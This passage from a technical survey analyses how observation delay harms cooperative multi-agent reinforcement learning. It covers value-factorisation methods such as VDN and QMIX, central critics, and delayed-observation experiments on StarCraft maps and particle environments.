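Al-Husseini and colleagues proved that their model is equivalent to $k$-step delayed communication. To represent a delay of $k$ steps, the blackboard records every agent's actions and observations at each step, but at time $t$ an agent can read only the entries up to time $t-k$. Those entries and the agent's own memory give it exactly the information it would have under $k$-step delayed sharing.

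"Equivalent" here means only that each model can be translated into the other after suitable changes to its states, observations and policies. Al-Husseini and colleagues also call their model equivalent both to a Dec-POMDP and to a POMDP in which all agents share everything, although these two have very different values for the same task. In a version of the tiger problem where two listening agents have a 75% chance of sharing their histories, the best value over eight steps is 12.2 without communication, 27.2 with occasional communication and 47.7 with full communication. The result is useful because it shows that $k$-step delay is a special case of the semi-decentralized model. Planning for that model is NEXP-complete, as it is for a Dec-POMDP.

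### What the models leave out

The table compares the five models on the four questions.

| Model | What arrives late | Length of the delay | Do agents know it? | Added to the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay-Aware Markov Game | Effects of actions | Fixed for each agent | Yes, from their own queues | Pending actions |
| DSID-POMDP | Observations of entities | Random for each agent and entity, up to a maximum | Only if observations have time stamps | Past states, and strictly also the latest delays |
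| Da-Dec-POMDP | Messages | Random, depending on the channel | Partly, from observing the channel | Nothing |
| Delayed-communication game | Messages | Random, up to a maximum | No | Buffer of messages |
| Semi-decentralized POMDP | Shared histories | Random time until the next contact | They know whether they are in contact | Time until the next contact |

None of these models has an explicit term for *packet loss*, where a message or observation never arrives. Gao and colleagues assume reliable delivery, and Al-Husseini and colleagues assume that sharing is instantaneous and noiseless when it happens. The DSID-POMDP can represent short losses, because an agent that misses an observation keeps the previous one. If the maximum delay is two steps, the agent can miss two observations in a row after an up-to-date one, but not three. If each observation has an independent 10% chance of being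 lost, the chance of losing any given three in a row is 0.1%, so the model may be a good approximation. It is a poor approximation for a connection that fails for long periods.

Correlated delays are another difficulty, because a congested network can slow down all observations together, but the DSID-POMDP treats delays as independent once the state is known. One remedy is to make congestion part of the state. Gao and colleagues do something similar by including any hidden state of the delay process in $s_t$. Fu and colleagues draw delays from uniform distributions in their experiments, although their software can also calculate them from distances.

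Correlation can make a difference to the team even if each agent's own delays stay the same. Suppose that, before the target game begins, each agent receives a delay of either one step or three, with equal probability, and then follows its newest sighting. If both always have the same delay, the team earns 0.9 half of the time and 0.756 the other half, for an average of 0.828. If the delays are independent, they differ half of the time, and the team then earns only 0.738. The average falls to

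$$\tfrac14(0.9) + \tfrac14(0.756) + \tfrac12(0.738) = 0.783.$$

A model with independent delays would therefore underestimate this team's reward if both agents depend on the same network.

Several models also restrict how agents can influence delays. In the delayed-communication game, delays don't depend on what the agents do. Gao and colleagues also treat requests for messages as arriving immediately, although the replies take up to five steps in their experiments. In the DSID-POMDP, agents can shorten a delay by moving closer if the delay depends on distance, but they can't choose which observation arrives first, whereas a sender in VIL2C can.

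The DSID-POMDP excludes relayed information because each entity transmits only its own state. The message models allow it, but they record the delay of the message rather than the age of its content. If predator 2 last saw the prey two steps before sending a message that takes one step to arrive, predator 1 receives a sighting that is three steps old, but the model records a delay of one step.

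## Why VDN and QMIX learn poorly from delayed observations

Delay can reduce a team's reward in two ways. The agents lack information that no policy can replace, and the learning method may fail to find the best joint policy for the information they still have. In the switching-target game with a delay of three steps for both agents, missing information limits the team to a reward of at most 0.756 per step. Teams trained with VDN or QMIX may earn less than that, because these methods fit a team value instead of searching for the best joint policy directly.

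### One update with delayed input

Take the version of the game in which the team earns 1 only if both agents pick the right side. Both have a delay of three steps, and the discount factor is 0.9. At step 10 their newest sighting, from step 7, shows the target on the left. Suppose each agent's utility is currently 2.6 for the side of the newest sighting and 2.4 for the other side. A VDN update then goes as follows:

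1. Each agent's network processes its delayed history and outputs 2.6 for left and 2.4 for right, so both agents go left.
2. The mixer adds the two utilities, which gives a team value of 5.2.
3. The environment pays a reward $r$ that depends on where the target is at step 10, not at step 7.
4. At step 11 the agents receive the sighting from step 8. Whichever side it shows, the highest utilities again add up to 5.2, so the learning target is $r + 0.9 \times 5.2 = r + 4.68$.
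5. If the game's target is still on the left, $r$ is 1 and the TD error is 0.48. If it has moved, $r$ is 0 and the TD error is −0.52. The error flows back through the sum and changes the value of "left" in both networks.

The average error is $0.756 \times 0.48 - 0.244 \times 0.52 = 0.236$, so the utilities rise. But 24.4% of these updates lower the value of going left, even though left was the best choice given what the agents knew.

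The reward and the action still belong together, as Sintes and colleagues showed for TD updates under observation delay. The mismatch is between the observation and the state that produced the reward. In general, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(r_t + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}_{t+1},\mathbf{a}',m_{t+1};\theta^-) - Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}_t,\mathbf{a}_t,m_t;\theta)\Big)^2\Big],$$

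where the histories $\mathbf{h}_t$ contain only delayed observations, $r_t$ depends on the present state, and $m_t$ is whatever extra input the mixer receives. VDN's mixer receives none. Fu and colleagues write the loss more simply, with the team value as a function of the state. That shorthand hides the problem, because VDN has no access to the state at any point in the update.

### Averaging brings the actions' values closer together

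A delayed history is compatible with several present states, so its value is an average over them. In the notation of Amato's textbook, the value of a joint action weights each state by its probability given the joint history:

$$Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) = \sum_s P(s\mid\mathbf{h})\,Q(\mathbf{h},s,\mathbf{a}).$$

This average is the correct value for agents that know only their histories. But averaging shrinks the differences in value between actions, and VDN shrinks them further.

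Let $b = (1+0.8^k)/2$ be the probability that the side of the newest sighting is still right. If both agents go to that side, the team's expected reward is $b$. If both go to the other side it is $1-b$, and if they split up it is 0. Early in training, both agents explore at random and try all four combinations equally often. The best least-squares fit of a sum then gives each action the average reward it earned across the teammate's actions, up to a constant. That average is $b/2$ for the seen side and $(1-b)/2$ for the other side, so the gap between an agent's two utilities is

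$$\frac{b}{2}-\frac{1-b}{2} = \frac{0.8^k}{2}.$$

Future rewards do not change the gap, because the agents cannot influence the target.

If one agent leaves the seen side while its teammate stays, the team loses $b$. VDN's gap is always $b - 0.5$. At a delay of ten steps, the true loss is 0.554 but the gap is only 0.054, so an agent's utilities reflect less than a tenth of the loss from a wrong choice.

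Agents can easily misjudge a small gap. Suppose each agent's estimate of the gap has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Delay | Reward if both follow the newest sighting | VDN's gap | Chance that the agents split up | Reward with these errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 1 | 0.5 | almost 0 | 1 |
| 3 steps | 0.756 | 0.256 | 1% | 0.748 |
| 6 steps | 0.631 | 0.131 | 17% | 0.520 |
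| 10 steps | 0.554 | 0.054 | 42% | 0.314 |

With a ten-step delay, the team would earn more by ignoring its sightings and always going left, which earns 0.5. An agent playing alone with the same error would still earn about 0.54 of a possible 0.55, because its gap is twice as large and a wrong choice loses little reward when the two sides are almost equally likely.

The size of the gap follows from the mathematics of this game, but the size of the errors and their independence between agents are assumptions. Implementations often use one network for all agents, so two agents with identical inputs would make identical errors and stay coordinated. In practice the inputs differ because agents in different places observe different things, and Fu and colleagues also include each agent's identity in its input. Their experiments measure rewards and win rates, which do not show how much of the performance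 loss comes from small gaps.

### A payoff table that no monotonic mixer can fit

Without delay, QMIX avoids VDN's distortion because it can represent more than a sum. If the agents know the target's side, the team earns 1 when both go there and 0 otherwise. Moving an agent to that side never lowers the reward, whatever its teammate does, so a monotonic mixer fits these rewards exactly.

With a delay, a monotonic mixer cannot fit the expected rewards. Going to the seen side raises the agent's expected reward from 0 to $b$ if the teammate also goes there, but lowers it from $1-b$ to 0 if the teammate goes to the other side. The agent's utilities can rank the two sides in only one order, and the mixer has to keep that order for both of the teammate's actions. The proof holds for any $b$ strictly between 0 and 1, and therefore for any delay of one step or more.

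The table shows the possible fits at a delay of three steps, again with all four combinations equally frequent.

| Agent 1, agent 2 | Expected reward | VDN's fit | Best monotonic fit | A worse monotonic fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen side, seen side | 0.756 | 0.506 | 0.756 | 0.378 |
| Seen side, other side | 0 | 0.250 | 0.081 | 0.378 |
| Other side, seen side | 0 | 0.250 | 0.081 | 0 |
| Other side, other side | 0.244 | −0.006 | 0.081 | 0.244 |

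The best monotonic fit spreads the 0.244 evenly over three combinations. Its error is small, it gives the right value for the best joint action, and both agents still go to the seen side. So losing monotonicity does not by itself lead to a wrong choice in this game.

In the more worrying last column, agent 1 prefers the seen side and agent 2 the other, so they always split up and earn nothing. The sum of squared errors is 0.29, compared with 0.04 for the best fit, but no small change improves it. To reverse agent 2's preference, training would first have to make its two utilities equal. The mixer would then have to fit the 0.244 in the last row and the 0 above it with a single value, which would raise the error to 0.32. The bad fit is therefore a local minimum of the loss. Without delay, the last row would also be 0, so making the utilities equal would not raise the error and the trap would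 disappear. Even with delay, VDN does not have this trap, because the least-squares fit of a sum has only one minimum.

Whether QMIX gets stuck like this is an open question. A freshly initialized mixer may behave almost like a sum and help the agents escape, and the data change as exploration declines. Getting stuck is a plausible reason why some training runs fail completely while others succeed.

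QPLEX has a less restrictive mixer and could in theory represent the averaged table. But Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) argue in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that its usual implementation does not match the theory. The implementation computes the mixing weights from the state, while the proof of QPLEX's full expressiveness requires them to depend on the joint history.

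### Stale observations or the true state as the mixer's input

Fu and colleagues tested QMIX with hypernetworks that compute the mixer's weights from either all the agents' delayed observations joined together or the true state. They call the second version a "delay-reconciled critic". It is the *true-state critic*, a central value function that receives the undelayed state during training.

The advantage of delayed observations is that the mixer is missing the same information as the agents. In the target game, it correctly learns that following the newest sighting is worth 0.756. The disadvantage is noise, because the same input and actions sometimes earn 1 and sometimes 0, and nothing in the mixer's input explains the difference. The variance of the reward is $b(1-b)$, which is 0 without delay, 0.18 at a delay of three steps and 0.25 at ten. If different entities have different delays,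 the joined observations can also describe a situation that never occurred, like the positions that predator 1 observed in the earlier example.

A mixer that receives the true state can account for these rewards. When the target has moved since the last sighting, the agents' preference for the seen side no longer fits the rewards, and the mixer can set its weights for that state to zero so that the TD error doesn't reach the utilities. In the update described above, this would remove the 24.4% of corrections that penalize the agents because the target happened to move.

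The same mechanism can make the agents too optimistic, because they also stop learning from bad outcomes. With random exploration and a three-step delay, the best monotonic fit for "the target has moved" gives every joint action a value of 0.25. The average value of following the sighting is then $0.756 + 0.244 \times 0.25 = 0.817$, which is too high.

This can change which action an agent prefers, and one agent is enough to show it. Suppose the agent can pick a side as before or take a safe action that always pays 0.78. The safe action is the best, since following the sighting pays 0.756 on average. A mixer with delayed input learns all three averages exactly, and the agent plays safe. A mixer with the true state has to use one ranking of the three actions for both states:

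- If the seen side ranks first and the safe action second, the fit is perfect when the target has stayed, and the sum of squared errors is 0.55 when it has moved. The weighted average is 0.135.
- If the safe action ranks first and the seen side second, the sums are 0.02 and 0.50, and the weighted average is 0.140.

Minimizing the loss therefore favours the riskier action. When $\epsilon$, the probability of a random action, falls to 0.05, ranking the safe action first gives a lower loss again. The agent may then return to the safe action, unless it is stuck in a local minimum.

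Marchesini and colleagues proved that the state introduces no additional bias into QMIX, which seems to rule this out. They argue that because the mixer is monotonic in every state, the joint action with the highest team value consists of each agent's highest-utility action. Although the state can change the team value, the same joint action maximizes it in every state and therefore under any belief over states.

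However, the proof takes the utilities as given. It shows that agents do not need the state to act consistently with the mixer, but not that they learn the same utilities as they would without the state. In the safe-action example, the maximizing action is the same in both states, but the mixer's input has changed the utilities that training produces. Marchesini and colleagues also could not extend the proof to Weighted QMIX, a variant that gives more weight to better joint actions during training.

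They also tested how much the information in the state matters, by replacing it with random numbers or zeros. The tests used SMACLite, a lighter version of the StarCraft benchmark, where a return of 20 means that the team wins every battle. On a map called 5s10z, after they had tuned the settings for each input, the average returns were:

| Mixer's input | QMIX | QPLEX |
|---|---|---|
| True state | 15.8 | 16.2 |
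| Random numbers | 14.5 | 18.0 |
| Zeros | 14.7 | 18.3 |

After tuning, the state improved QMIX's performance by about one point, and QPLEX did better without it. Before tuning, replacing the state with random numbers had lowered QMIX's performance significantly. Rashid and colleagues also found the state essential to QMIX's advantage on maps with several types of unit. A result from one tuned map is not enough to overturn that finding, but it suggests that part of the state's apparent benefit depends on the settings.

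None of these tests involved delay. With a delay, the state contains more information that the agents' histories lack, so both the benefit and the risk should grow. When Fu and colleagues compared the two inputs under delay, using the true state improved performance on some maps and reduced it on others.

### Teammates that change during the delay

For a single agent with an augmented state, old experience stays valid because the agent's belief about the present does not depend on its policy. In a team, an agent's belief can depend on its teammates' policies, so the same delayed observation can lead to a different belief later in training, as those policies change.

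In the example of the bit that two agents can flip, a three-step-old observation is useless while the teammate acts at random, but very informative once $\epsilon$ has fallen to 0.05. VDN and QMIX learn from a replay buffer that can hold experience from both periods, and the agent learns from the older experience to ignore its observation.

Exploration can last for much of the training. Fu and colleagues lower $\epsilon$ steadily from 1 to 0.05, over 50,000 steps in the particle environments and over either 100,000 or 5 million of the 6 million training steps on the StarCraft maps. Exploration still matters for large teams once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.05. On 6h_vs_8z, each agent's five teammates take a total of 15 actions during a three-step delay, and the chance that none of these actions was random is only 46%.

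Exploration and delay also interact in the target game, where nobody can influence the state. Let $p$ be the probability that the teammate goes to the side of the newest sighting. An agent earns $pb$ on average if it goes there too and $(1-p)(1-b)$ if it goes to the other side. VDN's gap is the difference between these,

$$pb-(1-p)(1-b) = p+b-1,$$

which equals $0.8^k/2$ when the teammate acts at random. If both agents learn to follow the sighting and $\epsilon$ falls to 0.05, $p$ rises to 0.975. The gap at a delay of ten steps then grows from 0.054 to 0.529, so the danger of small gaps is greatest early in training.

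But the gap can also become negative if $p$ is below $1-b$, which is impossible without delay. With a three-step delay, the teammate would have to go to the seen side less than 24% of the time, and with a ten-step delay, less than 45%. With a long delay, a slight early preference for the wrong side is therefore enough to make the other agent prefer it too. The team can then settle on always going to the side opposite the one it saw. Neither agent can improve on this alone, although the team earns only 0.244 instead of 0.756 at three steps, and 0.446 instead of 0.554 at ten.

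Delay also makes disagreements harder to resolve. Suppose agent 1 follows the sighting, agent 2 goes to the other side, and $\epsilon$ is 0.05. Without delay, agent 2's gap is 0.975 and agent 1's is 0.025. Both are positive, so agent 2 joins agent 1. With a delay of one step, $b$ is 0.9. Agent 2's gap is still positive at 0.875, but agent 1's is now −0.075. If both adjust fully to each other's past behaviour, they swap sides and disagree again. A replay buffer and small learning steps make such a perfect swap unlikely, but the two agents' corrections still work against each other.

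These calculations prove that the effects exist in small games, but the evidence that they matter in larger ones is indirect. The grid-world test by Sintes and colleagues in which agents could block each other supports the general idea that unseen teammates disturb learning. But it used Q-learning tables without a mixer, so it does not measure the effect on VDN or QMIX.

### What a recurrent network can recover

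A recurrent network could in principle partly compensate for the delay. Fu and colleagues give every agent a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a network that learns which parts of its summary of past observations to keep and which to overwrite. With a fixed delay of two steps, an agent that has just seen a prey at position 5 and then at position 6 can work out that the prey was moving right. If the prey has kept moving at the same speed, it is now at position 8.

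Random delays make even this difficult. In the earlier example with two predators, predator 1 received an observation of the prey at position 6 in step 3 and another of it at position 8 in step 4, which suggests a speed of two positions per step. The observations were actually made in steps 1 and 3, so the speed was one. A network that knew the ages of its observations could correct this error and would expect the prey at position 9. But the prey had just turned back and was at position 7, which no memory of past observations could have revealed.

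An agent also needs to know its own recent actions. Amato notes that observations alone are enough for deterministic policies, because the agent can work out what it must have done, but may not be enough for random ones. The random actions an agent takes during exploration are therefore missing from its memory unless its network receives them as input. Fu and colleagues give agents their last action as input in StarCraft but not in the particle environments. The omission probably does little harm, because an agent observes itself without delay and its movement reveals much of what it did.

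The network must also learn what to remember, using the same noisy TD errors that train the utilities. When teammates interact, it may need to remember observations from before the delay interval. This plausibly slows learning, but measuring by how much would require a comparison with a network given the correct belief.

In the target game with equal delays, the newest sighting already contains all the information the agents have. Even a network with perfect memory would therefore have the same $b$, the same small gap under random exploration and the same table that a monotonic mixer cannot fit.

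### Whether central critics avoid these problems

Policy-gradient methods directly adjust an agent's policy to raise its expected return, often using a critic. During centralized training, the critic can use information from all agents. It does not need a monotonic mixer, because the agents do not choose actions by maximizing its output, so it can represent the averaged payoff table exactly.

This turns out to help less than one might expect. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a central critic which uses all the agents' histories gives each policy the same expected gradient as a separate critic for each agent. An agent's own value is the average of the central value over everything it does not know:

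$$Q_i(h_i,a_i) = \mathbb{E}\big[Q(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{a}) \mid h_i,a_i\big].$$

A separate critic learns this average. A central critic distinguishes all the cases, but the policy can depend only on $h_i$, so the gradient averages over them.

They illustrate this with the Climb Game, a one-step game in which both agents choose one of three actions:

| | Agent 1 plays 1 | Agent 1 plays 2 | Agent 1 plays 3 |
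|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 2 plays 1 | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| Agent 2 plays 2 | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| Agent 2 plays 3 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If agent 2 plays at random, agent 1's three actions earn −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 on average. Agent 1 therefore learns to play action 3, and so does agent 2. In 50 runs per method, agents with a central critic and agents with separate critics both settled on a reward of 5 instead of 11. A single controller for both agents always found the actions that earn 11.

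In the target game with random exploration, the averages are again $b/2$ and $(1-b)/2$. A policy-gradient agent thus learns from the same weak signal as a VDN agent, a gap of $0.8^k/2$. It shifts its action probabilities gradually instead of acting on the sign of the gap immediately, so one estimation error may do less damage.

A critic can also use the true state, and what else it receives then matters. Lyu and colleagues proved that a critic with *only* the state can give a biased gradient. Their example is a version of the two-door tiger problem in which both agents listen twice and then open the door that seems safer. Listening costs 2 in total per step. The critic does not know how often the agents have already listened, so it assumes that they may go on listening. It values listening at −18.175, wherever the tiger is, while the correct value at the start is −16.175. If both agents have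 already heard the tiger on the left twice, the correct value of listening once more is 17.93, but the critic's value is still −18.175. (Lyu and colleagues give the correct value as 19.93, which omits the cost of listening again.)

Such a critic does no harm in the target game, since the agents' actions affect neither the target nor what they will learn about it. It is riskier in tasks where a delayed agent should wait for its next observation before doing something irreversible. The benefit of waiting comes from what the agent will know, which the state alone does not include.

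Lyu and colleagues proved that a critic that receives both the histories and the state gives an unbiased gradient, but that the variance is at least as large as with histories alone. Ignoring future rewards, if both agents in the target game follow their sightings, a history-based critic always assigns the choice a value of $b$, while a critic that also receives the state assigns it 1 or 0, depending on the target's actual position. The variance of these values is $b(1-b)$, the same as that of the rewards that a mixer with stale input has to fit.

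They count QMIX among the methods that combine histories with the state. But their proof assumes the critic has learned the values exactly, which a monotonic mixer often cannot do, so the proof does not rule out QMIX making the mistake in the safe-action example.

Lyu and colleagues found that critics given both histories and the state often did best despite their higher variance, because they were easier to train. They found no significant difference between the types of critic on most benchmarks, including popular ones, and attribute this to agents being able to observe too much in these benchmarks. Delay reduces what agents can observe, so the choice of critic may matter more in delayed versions of the same tasks.

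Central critics thus remove the problem caused by the monotonic mixer, but not those caused by averaging, unseen teammates and limited memory. Experiments also show that policy gradients do not prevent the losses from delay. Sintes and colleagues trained two-legged walkers with proximal policy optimization, a widely used actor-critic method, and the walkers' returns still fell as the delay grew.

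### How delay differs from other kinds of partial observability

Formally, none of these problems is specific to delay, because a team with delayed observations is a Dec-POMDP like any other. Any hidden state forces an agent to average, Rashid and colleagues described how a monotonic mixer fails when histories are identical, and the Climb Game has no hidden state at all.

Delay can do less harm than sensor noise. Suppose two agents had up-to-date but noisy sensors, each right 75.6% of the time, with independent errors. If both agents followed their latest reading, they would both be right only 57% of the time. Two agents with the same three-step delay always have the same sighting, so they are both right 75.6% of the time and earn 0.756 on average. Delay loses this advantage when the agents' delays differ.

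Delay makes everything outside the agent uncertain, including the enemy right in front of it, whereas a limited sight range hides only distant units. A task in which a simple reactive policy worked well may therefore require prediction once observations are delayed. The uncertainty also depends on the teammates' policies, even when they act in full view, because the agent sees their actions too late.

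A delayed observation eventually arrives, which makes learning easier because the agent can then compare what it believed about a past moment with what was true. During training in a simulator, the true observation is available immediately.

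## How much performance delay costs in experiments

A team trained without observation delay treats old observations as current when it runs on machines with delayed sensors. If the team trains under delay from the start, its agents may never learn to act well together. Fu and colleagues measured the performance lost in both cases on the three particle tasks and three StarCraft maps described in the first section.

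### How the tests worked

Fu and colleagues used FT-QMIX in most of their tests. A filter between the environment and the agents delays what each agent observes about teammates, enemies and objects, but not information about the agent itself or its available actions. During training, the filter draws delays from a uniform distribution, and the settings imply a range of 3 to 9 steps in the particle environments and 0 to 6 in StarCraft. After training, they turned off exploration and ran 1,280 episodes for each policy and delay.

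The average training delay is probably shorter than the middle of the range, because an observation can age by only one step at a time. Suppose the StarCraft filter draws a number from 0 to 6 for an entity at every step. For the delay $d$ to be at least $m$, the new draw must be at least $m$ and the previous delay at least $m-1$. In the long run, therefore,

$$P(d \ge m) = \frac{7-m}{7}\,P(d \ge m-1).$$

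Adding these probabilities for $m=1$ to 6 gives an average delay of 2.0 steps instead of 3. A six-step delay occurs only 0.6% of the time, so a test with a fixed delay of six steps is almost as unfamiliar to the agents as one with eight, which is outside the training range.

The preprint does not state how many training runs (seeds) each result is based on, or what its ± margins mean. The margins look like chance variation between batches of 32 test battles. If a policy wins 80.2% of its battles, its win rate should have a standard deviation of 7.0 points across such batches, and the preprint gives a margin of 7.1. If half of the batches came from a training run that wins 70% and half from one that wins 90%, the margin would be about 12 points.

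Each result may therefore come from a single training run. The tests are precise, since chance shifts an 80% win rate over 1,280 battles by only about one percentage point. But a second training run could produce a very different policy, and the margins don't measure that variation.

### Training without delay and training with it

The first table shows the share of StarCraft battles won at each fixed test delay. Fu and colleagues call the policy trained without delay "Oracle" and the one trained with delay "Base".

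| Map | Training | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | without delay | 99.7% | 64.6% | 26.6% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| 3s_vs_5z | with delay | 82.9% | 79.3% | 84.9% | 69.9% | 65.0% |
| 5m_vs_6m | without delay | 84.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 5m_vs_6m | with delay | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 6h_vs_8z | without delay | 92.0% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
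| 6h_vs_8z | with delay | 0.6% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The second shows average rewards in the particle environments, where an episode lasts 25 steps.

| Task | Training | 0 steps | 3 steps | 6 steps | 9 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| tag | without delay | 213.4 | 136.2 | 84.5 | 70.1 | 66.1 |
| tag | with delay | 110.2 | 135.2 | 125.4 | 112.6 | 101.5 |
| spread | without delay | −33.1 | −37.6 | −48.8 | −59.9 | −67.2 |
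| spread | with delay | −40.4 | −38.1 | −40.3 | −44.2 | −46.5 |
| reference | without delay | −17.6 | −22.5 | −31.1 | −38.2 | −43.7 |
| reference | with delay | −29.5 | −28.6 | −30.3 | −34.3 | −36.8 |

Policies trained without delay perform much worse on every task when observations are delayed, but performance drops much faster on some tasks than on others as the delay grows. On 5m_vs_6m, a two-step delay lowers the win rate from 84.8% to 0%. On 3s_vs_5z, the same delay reduces wins by about a third. On tag, the reward falls by 36% with a three-step delay and by 69% with a twelve-step delay.

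A random delay seems to lower these policies' scores about as much as a fixed delay of the same average length. Under random delays of 6 to 12 steps, whose average the growth rule would reduce to about 8, the policies scored 74.8 on tag, −56.4 on spread and −36.1 on reference. Interpolating between the results for fixed delays of 6 and 9 steps gives 74.9, −56.2 and −35.8 for a fixed delay of 8.

When a policy trained without delay is tested with delay, its drop in performance does not measure how much information the delay hides. In the spread task, the landmarks never move, but each agent observes their positions relative to its own. Suppose a landmark is at position 10 and an agent has moved from 4 to 7 in the last three steps. With a three-step delay, the agent sees the landmark 6 units ahead and heads for position 13. If it remembered that it was at 4 when it made the observation, it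 could work out the landmark's exact position, so the delay hides only its teammates' recent movements.

Training under delay gives agents a chance to learn such corrections, but it did not always help. With a delay of three steps, this training lowered the reward on reference and did not improve it on tag or spread. With delays of six steps or more, it improved the reward on all three tasks. On 3s_vs_5z, the team trained under delay won between 65% and 85% of the time at every delay, but on the other two maps it almost never won.

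The team trained under delay lost on 5m_vs_6m even when every observation arrived on time. This suggests that it never learned to fight well but doesn't prove it, because a policy adapted to delay can do worse without it. On tag, the team trained under delay scored 135.2 with a three-step delay and only 110.2 with none, presumably because it corrected for a delay that was no longer there.

FT-VDN did slightly worse than FT-QMIX under delay, most clearly on the reference task. Fu and colleagues compared the two only in the particle environments. A comparison on 5m_vs_6m would have been more informative, because VDN cannot get caught in the local minimum described for QMIX in the previous section.

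### Win rates and rewards can disagree

Teams with win rates near zero can still differ in reward, because StarCraft agents earn it mainly by damaging and killing enemies. On 5m_vs_6m with a delay of two steps, the team trained without delay earned 4.8 and the team trained under delay earned 8.4. The team trained without delay earned 18.5 when it was also tested without delay. Training under delay therefore improved the agents' performance, but not enough to win against a larger force.

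On 3s_vs_5z, the team with the lower win rate earned the higher reward. When tested without delay, the team trained under delay won 82.9% of its battles and earned an average reward of 21.9, while the team trained without delay won 99.7% and earned 21.0. This is probably because the Zealots' shields recharge, so agents can earn more by damaging the same shields again in a longer battle. Part of the lower win rate on this map may therefore come from a flaw in the reward, which does not always favor winning, rather than from delay.

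### Missing information or failed learning

One can separate the two causes by changing how a team trains but not what information it has at test time. If the changed team wins more often, the original team had enough information to do better and failed to use it. Fu and colleagues tried two such changes on the StarCraft maps, separately and together.

One training aid is the true-state critic, which gives QMIX's mixer the present state instead of the agents' delayed observations. The other is *early undelayed input*, which Fu and colleagues call curriculum learning. The agents receive undelayed observations for the first million of the 6 million training steps. The probability of receiving them then falls steadily, reaching zero at 4 million steps. Neither aid is available at test time, and none of the policies below has a compensator.

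| Map | Training aid | 0 steps | 2 steps | 4 steps | 6 steps | 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_5z | early undelayed input | 97.0% | 95.5% | 95.1% | 93.8% | 88.4% |
| 3s_vs_5z | true-state critic | 97.0% | 98.0% | 92.3% | 74.8% | 33.0% |
| 3s_vs_5z | both | 92.4% | 96.8% | 80.6% | 44.5% | 4.5% |
| 5m_vs_6m | early undelayed input | 1.1% | 2.7% | 3.4% | 2.3% | 0.7% |
| 5m_vs_6m | true-state critic | 7.3% | 15.9% | 12.1% | 0.4% | 0.1% |
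| 5m_vs_6m | both | 58.1% | 80.2% | 57.2% | 20.5% | 3.0% |
| 6h_vs_8z | early undelayed input | 4.4% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 6h_vs_8z | true-state critic | 3.1% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 6h_vs_8z | both | 50.8% | 70.6% | 12.7% | 2.7% | 0.3% |

On 5m_vs_6m with a two-step delay, the two aids together raised the win rate from 0.4% to 80.2%. The agents' observations were equally delayed in both cases, so failed learning accounts for at least 79.8 of the 84.4 percentage points that the unaided team lost to the delay. On 6h_vs_8z, it accounts for at least 69.6 of 91.0 points.

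The rest could be due to missing information or further failures of learning. These could also explain the low win rates at longer delays, such as 12.7% on 6h_vs_8z at four steps. The best team with a compensator wins more than half of its battles in that setting, although it also receives some information about the delays. The experiments therefore give a lower limit for the loss from failed learning, but don't directly measure the loss from missing information.

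The two aids help much more together than their separate results suggest. With a two-step delay on 5m_vs_6m, early undelayed input alone adds 2.3 points and the true-state critic alone adds 15.5, while using both adds 79.8. Apparently there are at least two obstacles, and either one is enough to keep the team from winning.

One obstacle seems to arise early in training. Fu and colleagues observed that performance in StarCraft usually begins to rise only after an initial phase with little progress, whereas in the particle environments it rises almost immediately. Giving agents undelayed observations early in training made no useful difference in the particle environments, but in StarCraft it may let them discover basic tactics before they have to cope with old observations.

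The other obstacle seems to be noise in the mixer's updates when its input is delayed. A critic that sees the true state reduces this noise, which may help the agents keep their tactics once their own observations are delayed.

These results fit the previous section's account of noisy TD errors, small gaps between utilities and local minima early in training. They do not show which of these mechanisms matters most, because Fu and colleagues measured none of them directly. They do show that a monotonic mixer does not by itself prevent success under delay, since the team that won 80.2% also used one.

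The comparison of critics doesn't isolate the effect of delay, because the true state also includes information that no agent can see. Giving the mixer the agents' joined observations without delay would separate the two effects. The team trained without delay appears to have had this kind of input and won 84.8% of games on 5m_vs_6m, so the input format alone is unlikely to stop a team from learning.

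Differences between training runs could also have affected these results, especially since Fu and colleagues credit early undelayed input with reducing convergence failures that depend on the random seed. But chance probably does not explain the overall pattern, because on both 5m_vs_6m and 6h_vs_8z, all three versions without the full pair failed and the version with it succeeded.

### Why both aids together can make things worse

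On 3s_vs_5z, the true-state critic helps at short delays but hurts at long ones, raising the win rate from 79.3% to 98.0% at two steps and lowering it from 65.0% to 33.0% at eight. Early undelayed input alone gives a win rate of 88.4% at eight steps, and adding the true-state critic reduces this to 4.5%.

This map requires *kiting*, in which the Stalkers shoot from a distance and retreat before the Zealots can reach them. An agent that doesn't know how close a Zealot is should keep farther away than usual. But as in the safe-action example in the previous section, a mixer with the true state can account for bad outcomes that the agents could not foresee, so the agents may not learn to be cautious.

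But the harm appears mainly at delays the agents had rarely or never met in training. The version with early undelayed input won 95.9% of its battles under random delays of 0 to 6 steps, the range it trained on, and 94.8% under random delays of 3 to 9 steps. Between the same two ranges, the win rate fell from 98.1% to 84.8% for the version with the true-state critic, and from 97.0% to 74.7% for the version with both. The true-state critic therefore seems to make the policy fit its training delays more closely and handle longer ones worse. It is unclear whether excessive optimism causes this, and chance could explain part of it, since each version may have been trained only once.

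In the particle environments, the effect of the true-state critic depends more on the task than on the delay. With a delay of three steps, the critic raised the reward on tag from 135.2 to 156.9 and on reference from −28.6 to −26.1, but lowered the reward on spread from −38.1 to −39.2. Each task's reward changed in the same direction at every other delay tested.

### Robots and other continuous tasks

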